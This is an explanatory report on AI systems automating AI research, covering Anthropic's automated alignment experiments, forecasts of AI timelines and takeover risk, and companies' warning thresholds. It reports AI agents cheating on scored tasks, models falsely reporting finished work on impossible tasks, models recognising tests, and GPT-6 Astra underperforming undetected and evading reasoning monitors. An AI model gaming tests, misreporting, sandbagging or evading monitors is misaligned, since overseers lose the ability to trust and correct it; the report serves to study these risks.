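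The reviewer still missed the other two thirds, and writing more code can cancel out the benefit. Suppose a company writes eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, and human reviewers miss the same share of them as before. Even if an automated reviewer catches a third of the bugs they miss, more than five times as many would get through as before. The assumption about bugs per line is plausible, since many Anthropic staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code, but not yet better.

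The test may not predict the reviewer's performance on new code either. It covered bugs that had caused incidents, so someone had eventually noticed them. A subtle error in an experiment may lead researchers to the wrong conclusion without ever causing an incident. People wrote much of Anthropic's older code, but Claude writes most of the new code, and a model may miss in review the same mistakes it makes when writing. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms, which people have to check and may learn to ignore.

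### When a model tests its successor

A model can write the tests for its successor, grade the answers and summarise the results for the people who decide whether to release it.

Good tests are hard to write. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI researcher tests whether a model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The AI researcher saves the test in a file with "scheming" in the name, which reveals the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it. Models can also pick up on much subtler clues.

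A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to figures collected by Lermen, only about 1% of Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts contained a statement that it was being tested, but probes of its internal workings detected that awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. A reviewer relying on a summary of what the model wrote would have missed almost all of this awareness. Lermen also warns that AI researchers looking for efficiency might adopt designs in which successors no longer reason in readable words, which would make monitoring what models write even less effective.

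Grading can also be unreliable. Anthropic used a Claude judge to compare models' research suggestions with people's choices, and checked that the judge was not biased toward AI suggestions. That check would not detect whether the judge made the same mistakes as the models about what counts as good research, though the judge had information about how each session turned out.

Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be common, because copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and related models often have similar training data. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10% of serious flaws. Three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would together miss only 0.1%. But if half of the flaws each reviewer misses are ones that all three miss, the three together still miss about 5%, and adding a thousand more copies would hardly change that.

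The same problem affects conclusions that rest on many studies, which can be badly wrong even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, all written by one model, that each suggest its successor is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming seemed to be 50% beforehand, and each paper is twice as likely to appear if the successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls below 0.1%. If they all depend on the same unproven assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, it falls only to 33%.

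Tests also become less informative as models improve. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A near-perfect score on a safety test is particularly hard to interpret, because the model may be safe, the test may be too easy, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

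AI can write new tests quickly, but a flaw in one can affect later models. If an AI invents a faulty measure of honesty, later researchers may train models to do well on it. Each new model then looks more honest than the last, whether or not it is, and nobody who sees the scores has a reason to question the measure.

In some plans for automated safety research, people first establish that one model is trustworthy, that model helps to assess its successor, and so on through many generations. If each assessment has a 5% chance of letting a serious flaw through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through in ten generations is about 40%. The flawed model then helps to assess the next one. Ten generations take ten years at one a year but only two and a half years at one every three months, which leaves people less time to improve the assessments along the way.

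Anthropic acknowledges the risk that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. But it also thinks models might become good enough at research to find safety methods that people have missed.

### The April 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment, in which Claude agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. This is a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The weak model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a future model that outperforms them.

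The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered". If the weak teacher scores 60% on a task and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model scores 75% after learning only from the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of those points, or 75% of the gap.

The two human researchers spent a week refining four promising methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five more days. Each copy had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its ideas. Together they worked 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The two people could not have worked nearly that many hours in a week, so the comparison was unequal. But a company can buy another 800 hours from Claude much more easily than it can hire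 more alignment researchers.

The agents did best when each had a different starting point, even a vague one. Otherwise, they settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. This fits the worry about shared blind spots, and suggests that prompting can reduce them somewhat. Giving the agents a fixed workflow made their results much worse.

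The methods transferred unevenly. The best one, developed on chat tasks, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Both models in the experiment were small. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suspects the trial was too limited, since it covered one idea with a simple scoring method. It also notes that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they had.

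Some agents cheated. On the mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model pick it, bypassing the weak teacher. On a coding task, another ran the code to get the answers it was supposed to predict. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

People still chose the problem and the scoring, caught the cheating, and checked whether the methods worked elsewhere. The problem had a single clear score, which Anthropic says is unusual in alignment. Adding agents speeds up the search for ideas but leaves people with more results to check, and Anthropic expects evaluation to replace idea generation as the main bottleneck.

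### Why capabilities may gain more than safety

Lermen argues that automation will speed up research on capabilities much more than research on safety. Capability research has clear scores, so an AI researcher can change a training method, run a coding benchmark and see whether the result improved. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026.

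Safety research is often hard to score automatically, because honesty and willingness to accept correction are difficult to define precisely enough for software to grade. A model can also behave well in a test and differently afterwards, whereas it can't fake the ability to solve a hard mathematics problem. Some questions are conceptual, such as what a system should do when two people it answers to give conflicting instructions, and more experiments would not necessarily settle them.

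Dangerous capabilities can improve along with useful ones. Lermen points to the Mythos model, which is strong at both attacking and defending computer systems. The difference between the two kinds of research also affects any plan to have AI oversee AI, because safety research has not yet produced a trustworthy AI overseer.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reach a similar view by considering how a field corrects its errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and they eventually gave up the idea after experiments contradicted it. That error lasted decades without serious harm, but a company that wrongly concludes a very capable model is safe may find out only after putting it to use, when it may be too late to correct the mistake. This could happen even if no model deliberately sabotages research,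 because an AI system that has learned to produce research people approve of will tend to make the mistakes people don't notice.

Models already make such mistakes on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. People can catch most errors of this kind today because somebody knows that the task is impossible, but in open research nobody has that knowledge.

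Some safety problems have decent benchmarks, and choosing a promising direction for capability research also takes judgement, so the contrast between capabilities and safety is not absolute. Lermen's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of safety that are hardest to measure, such as working out whether a model has hidden goals.

### AI as extra reviewers and safety researchers

Review and testing might keep up because AI adds labor to oversight as well as to development. The same models that write code can review it, build tests and look for safety methods, and they cost far less than people.

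The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up to the April experiment. Anthropic had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents worked on one behaviour at a time, searching the literature, proposing a method, training the model and testing it.

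The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the behaviour. According to Anthropic, the best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, without lowering the general abilities the researchers measured. The April methods had not transferred nearly as well.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could make more than 150 attempts in a single run. The experiment therefore mainly shows how valuable it is to make many attempts when there is a good way to score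 them.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, it had tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The weaker model therefore did much of the stronger one's safety training in that time, at least as measured by the benchmarks.

Many familiar problems remained. Of the methods the agents proposed for flattery, 98% used one published technique, so the agents added far more attempts than new ideas. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most of them, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the monitor and the agents were the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. A person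 who read 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of those 39, but would have found only two or three on average, so they would probably have learned that the agents cheat without learning which results to discard.

The study also covered only problems that have good benchmarks. In the full report, Anthropic calls such problems comparatively safe to automate because an objective test, rather than a fallible person's judgment, determines whether a fix works. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a production model would normally undergo.

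### How much safety work has to speed up

The reply can be right even if safety research gains less from AI than capability research does. In the earlier formula, the lead time *L* stayed fixed. If AI makes the safety work *a* times as fast, the formula becomes

**time margin = *D/s* − *L/a***

Suppose that *s* = 2 in the earlier example, where *D* = 48 and *L* = 30. The table gives the margin in months, first if AI speeds up all of the safety work and then if half of it continues at human speed.

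| Speed-up of safety work *a* | Margin if AI speeds up all of it | Margin if AI speeds up half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −6 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 5.3 |

In the first case, a 1.25-fold speed-up in oversight work is enough, even though AI progress doubles in speed, because the example began with 18 months to spare. In the second case, the half of the work done by people takes 15 months no matter how good the AI is. If *s* rises above 3.2, the capability arrives before that half is finished, so no amount of AI help can make the oversight ready in time.

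The disagreement depends largely on how much of the safety work has to happen at human speed. AI can already do much of the coding and testing, but people still have to decide what counts as safe and whether the evidence is good enough, and auditors and governments have to be persuaded. A company also has to give its safety agents compute it could have used for capabilities.

Researchers can measure some of this. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one group hide errors in a collection of AI-written research while another group, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second group found nearly all the errors, including those planted by a copy of the reviewing model, the case for AI reviewers would be much stronger. If people with AI help did no better than people alone, Lermen's worry would look justified. Researchers could also repeat the August study on problems without a clear-cut score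 and have experts who know the right answer grade the results. The most informative test would be to check whether AI-designed safety fixes still work in production models several generations later, but that takes time.

### The UK institute's letter

On November 29, 2026, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister about these risks. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) described current safety techniques as significantly limited and saw "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

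In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors say that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models appears to be accelerating development. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that faster development could outpace the work of measuring what models can do, assessing the risks, and developing and testing safeguards. It also gives reasons progress might slow.

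A lack of reliable evidence that safety techniques will work is not evidence that they will fail. Anthropic's August results give some reason to hope that a few will carry over to stronger models. But the institute's staff have had access to some frontier models before release, so they would be more likely than most outsiders to know of any good evidence. Their warning is not entirely independent of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, though, since both come from the same institute.

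## How much time researchers and forecasters expect

In spring 2026, the median AI expert on a large forecasting panel expected human-level AI around 2050. In November, another group of forecasters expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Both forecasts could be right because they are about different events.

Forecasts about the speed of AI progress usually concern one of four events. AI research could become fully automated, so that a company no longer needs human researchers. Progress could reach a stated acceleration factor, such as three times an earlier pace. AI could match people at nearly all intellectual work. People could permanently lose control of AI systems. None of these events guarantees another. For example, a company might automate its research but never triple its pace of progress because it has to wait for compute. AI might also match people at nearly all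 intellectual work while remaining under human control.

The November forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR (2025) collected forecasts of a threefold acceleration, including some from superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the last two forecasts in the table to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

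| Event | Who made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace a company's whole research staff | Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Two years at three times the 2018–2024 pace, before 2029 | METR's experts and superforecasters, Aug 2025 | 20% and 8% |
| AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, Apr–May 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
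| AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | Christiano, Nov 2026 | About 1 in 3 within a year, if development doesn't slow |
| AI takeover | Christiano, Nov 2026 | About 10% within a year |

To meet the panel's definition of human-level AI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also has to be commercially available, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. A model that automated all of a company's AI research but was never sold would not meet this definition. A government that planned its oversight around 2050 could therefore miss the automation of AI research, which is the event that shortens its time the most.

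The date also assumes that the event happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so without the assumption, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard than the panel, requiring AI to beat top experts, yet it gives a 35–65% chance of this happening before 2028. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of the easier event by 2039. The panel answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, but the gap is so large that the two groups probably do disagree.

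### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, studied the reasons for such disagreements. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were at universities. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

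Most described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted that growth would be explosive because of technical constraints, most often compute. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, describes the dispute as one over the word "recursive", meaning whether improvements compound and how soon. Of the 21 who gave a clear view on the path, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Others thought matching them would take a breakthrough in memory, creativity or telling good ideas from bad ones.

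Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviewees offered three explanations. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, company researchers have watched progress beat expectations up close, and companies have a financial interest in hype. Seeing the work up close would make company researchers better informed, but self-selection and financial interest would bias them. Academics have biases too. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast gives some support to the company researchers' view that the path is clear, but much less to the idea that progress will keep accelerating.

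Seventeen interviewees worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Twenty clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and four expected a public release. If those who expected internal use are right, outsiders may not learn that research has been automated until some time after it happens.

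The counts describe only these 25 people, not the whole field. Researchers who find the subject interesting were probably more likely to agree to an interview, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude helped sort some of the interviews into them.

### METR's pilot study

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. The study defined this as "effective compute" growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines extra compute with better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute and its methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

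The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. When the experts were instead asked to suppose that a panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not. They apparently saw a big difference between doing research projects well and doing a researcher's whole job.

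The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use in one year and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration, partly because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such events. People who agree on how fast AI will improve can therefore still disagree about how urgently governments need to act.

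These medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. They also can't be compared directly with METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic, which uses a later baseline and a different measure.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated and superintelligence follows within a year. Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. It now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

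Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They then extrapolated the new data in several ways.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | Median February 2027 |
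| Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on research per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. They rely heavily on recent data from one company, and some of that data is staff members' guesses or Claude's ratings of its own work. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these dates are too early. The group published quickly and could not explain with confidence why its earlier model had been wrong.

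The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group responds to new evidence, but a forecast that moves this much on a few months of data could easily move again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new dates have moved too far and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

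If the group is right, a government that decides to act today has at most about 13 months. That is long enough to set up a testing body like the UK's, but only about a fifth of the time the EU took to turn a proposed law into enforceable rules.

### Christiano's probabilities

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. In the interview, which Patel published on November 16, he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He said an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

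The one-third figure assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that somebody does, so dividing one by the other does not show that a superintelligence would take over about 30% of the time. If developers go ahead at full speed without precautions, Christiano puts the risk of takeover at "significantly more than" 10%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a third figure, which covers three years and assumes that the companies take no proactive steps.

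*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also cited METR's findings. He doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. He also worries that their security is too weak for them to slow down safely, since someone could steal a powerful model or the methods behind it and race ahead. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix this, which he thinks would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. By his figures, superintelligence could arrive before they finish.

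These are one person's judgements, not measurements. But Christiano has led safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, so he knows the technology and the institutions better than most forecasters do.

### Reasons to expect more time

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually accept that AI may soon do AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, because other fields may need data that nobody can collect inside an AI company. METR's assessment provides no evidence on that question. Mowshowitz expects automated AI research to lead quickly to such AI, since an automated research staff could work on whatever the models still lack. Neither view has been tested, and they imply very different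 dates for general human-level AI.

Limited compute could also slow AI development. Tadepalli thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, in which case AI labour contributed less than METR estimated. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks added labour has already roughly doubled the speed of development and that this rules out the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks, though a bottleneck could still appear later.

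The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September that automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. METR's November estimate is evidence against part of his argument, because at one company the models themselves do seem to have improved faster. The estimate does not contradict his prediction that people will remain a bottleneck, which he welcomes because it helps them stay in control.

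*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's staff see and 41 times as long as those Google's staff see. If real work followed the same trend with a constant lag, a 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. That would move a forecast from 2027 to 2029. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

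Critics also distrust the source of the evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence just before a stock market listing with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Outsiders are right to give hidden evidence less weight. But a company trying to exaggerate would probably have published its highest figures, and Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than its private one.

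Even a sceptic's forecast can leave little time for oversight that is slow to build. The researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who debated him, gave more than 50%. Oversight that takes 30 months to build would be ready in mid-2029 if work began now. Erdil's forecast implies at least about a 20% chance that such AI would arrive first.

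### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic describes three possible futures without putting dates or probabilities on them.

| Scenario | What limits the pace | Anthropic's view | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Missing ideas, or shortages of chips and energy | Unlikely | Most |
| Gains compound under human direction | People's ability to choose research and check results | Where things are probably heading | Much less |
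| AI builds its successors | Compute and the discovery of more efficient methods | Plausible if trends continue | Much less, and hard to predict |

If progress stalls, governments gain time to prepare only for capabilities that don't exist yet. Companies already have models that can find serious software flaws faster than people can fix them, so oversight of that ability is late however fast AI progresses.

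In the middle scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more, but the steps people still perform would limit its pace. Outside reviewers could examine those steps, and a company could slow down by adding checks to them. If AI builds its successors, people would mostly oversee and verify research they no longer direct. Institutions would not speed up to match the pace of that research. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner or reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

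Anthropic considers the objection that choosing what to work on matters most, and that AI may never do it well. It replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Even if AI never learns to choose well, each researcher could direct far more work than before. This is a good argument for the middle scenario. The case for AI building its successors depends on AI's research judgement improving as its other skills have, and Anthropic calls its evidence on this narrow.

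### How past forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd also underestimated progress. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

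Other forecasts were also too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected models to reach 33% on a hard coding test by the end of 2030. A model did so shortly after the survey closed. One reader noted that a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so the test was a crude measure, but the forecast was still off by about five years.

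This record is a good reason to move older forecasts about coding and mathematics earlier, and probably those about AI research too, since so much of that research is coding. It is weaker evidence about the other events. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, which suggests that AI can improve much faster than it changes society.

Todd says his early forecasts underestimated progress largely because he was unsure whether the speedup that began in 2024 would last. If others made the same mistake, the dozens of missed forecasts share a cause and amount to only a few independent errors. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Moving recent forecasts earlier to make up for the old errors would therefore count the same evidence twice.

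Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so short-term accuracy doesn't show which group is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

The most aggressive forecasters have tended to be too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later data raised this estimate to about 75%. If the same group's new forecast is too fast by the same proportion, 13 months would become about 17, and a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by around May 2028 instead of the end of 2027.

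## Warning thresholds, reporting and outside audits

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research differ by years, so they are a poor guide to when a company should add safeguards. A company with a warning threshold doesn't need a date, because it promises to act once it reaches a level it set in advance. Reports and outside audits are ways to check that the company measures honestly and keeps its promise.

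### How a threshold gains time

A company has to choose something to measure, set the level early enough, notice when it gets there, and act. How early depends on the safeguards. Suppose they take *L* months to build, and the company needs another *m* months to measure its models and accept the result. The threshold then has to come at least *L* + *m* months before the dangerous capability. Faster development covers more ground in those months, so

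**minimum head start = *s* × (*L* + *m*)**

where the head start is in months of progress at the old pace. Take *L* = 6 and *m* = 4, which is slightly longer than METR's 113-day review. The threshold has to come 10 months ahead at the old pace and 20 months ahead at *s* = 2. A company that had allowed 12 months would have two to spare at the old pace. At twice the pace, the capability arrives six months after the threshold, measurement uses up four of them, and the safeguards are four months late.

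If the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI development, the time left for oversight has already halved when the company reaches it. One solution is to build the safeguards before that point. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a workshop, pairs two thresholds with four recommendations for companies to follow before they reach those thresholds.

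A poorly chosen indicator can raise the alarm needlessly or too late. A threshold based on the share of code that AI writes would have raised an alarm at Google DeepMind while, by the company's account, its models were improving no faster than before. A threshold based on the average pace of progress can raise the alarm too late. If the pace rises steadily from 1 to 3 over a year, the average for that year is only 2 when the current pace is already 3.

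Measurement also gets harder as models improve, as Kinniment and colleagues warn, and a model may not show everything it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It did so under instruction, so the result isn't evidence that it hides its abilities in normal use. But a company that relied on such evaluations could not be sure that a low score meant a weak model.

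A company usually decides for itself whether it has reached its warning threshold, and deciding that it has can be expensive. It can reduce the temptation to wait by agreeing to act as soon as it can't rule out having reached the threshold. OpenAI took this approach with hacking. After tests and expert assessments, it concluded one night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, and it told the public the next day.

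OpenAI's internal safeguards for GPT-6 Astra show what a threshold can achieve before release. The company encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored its use of tools, with alerts sent to people who could stop the work. It required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and paused work that didn't comply. OpenAI took these measures because of Astra's hacking ability and autonomy, and because of the Hugging Face incident. They make it easier to oversee a model that helps with research, but may not slow that research much.

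### Three companies, three definitions

Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research automation in July 2026. According to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, two conditions must hold for the threshold to be met. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than extra compute or another input.

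OpenAI's levels are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. All three companies write these rules themselves and can change them.

| Company and version | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | No separate level in Cotra's summary |
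| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | "Critical": AI research is fully automatic, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |

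OpenAI's High level probably comes before Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress. If an assistant at the High level doubled each researcher's output, research would be only about 1.5 times as fast with the same compute, according to Greenblatt's rule of thumb. OpenAI can also estimate how much a model would help before staff have used it for long, whereas Anthropic needs evidence about the pace of progress.

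The fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level comes very late. In the earlier example, where the capability is 48 months away and the oversight takes 30 months to build, *s* = 5 leaves less than ten months, so the oversight is about 20 months late. The speed-up must also last several months before it meets the threshold. OpenAI included full automation as an alternative trigger to avoid relying on this measure alone, but recognising full automation takes judgement too.

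Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". In October 2026 it said that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, which implies that it was below its first level. Koray Kavukcuoglu's later remark about recursive self-improvement doesn't settle whether it has since reached that level. One strength of the 2025 framework is that it extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities, so the company doesn't have to wait for a release date to review them.

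OpenAI has since reached its first level. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, fell short of that threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as calling Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" to meet it, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier.

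OpenAI increased monitoring and alignment checks for Astra. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the result but doubts that these steps would be enough when most needed. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes a High rating more believable than a lower one would have been, because a model can deliberately score below its true ability but can't easily score above it.

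### METR's criticism of the February report

A threshold is useful only if good evidence supports it. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling increasingly capable models. The report concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low.

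METR agreed in May that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey had weaknesses, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. This was probably the most important gap, because doubling the pace of research can be enough to make oversight late.

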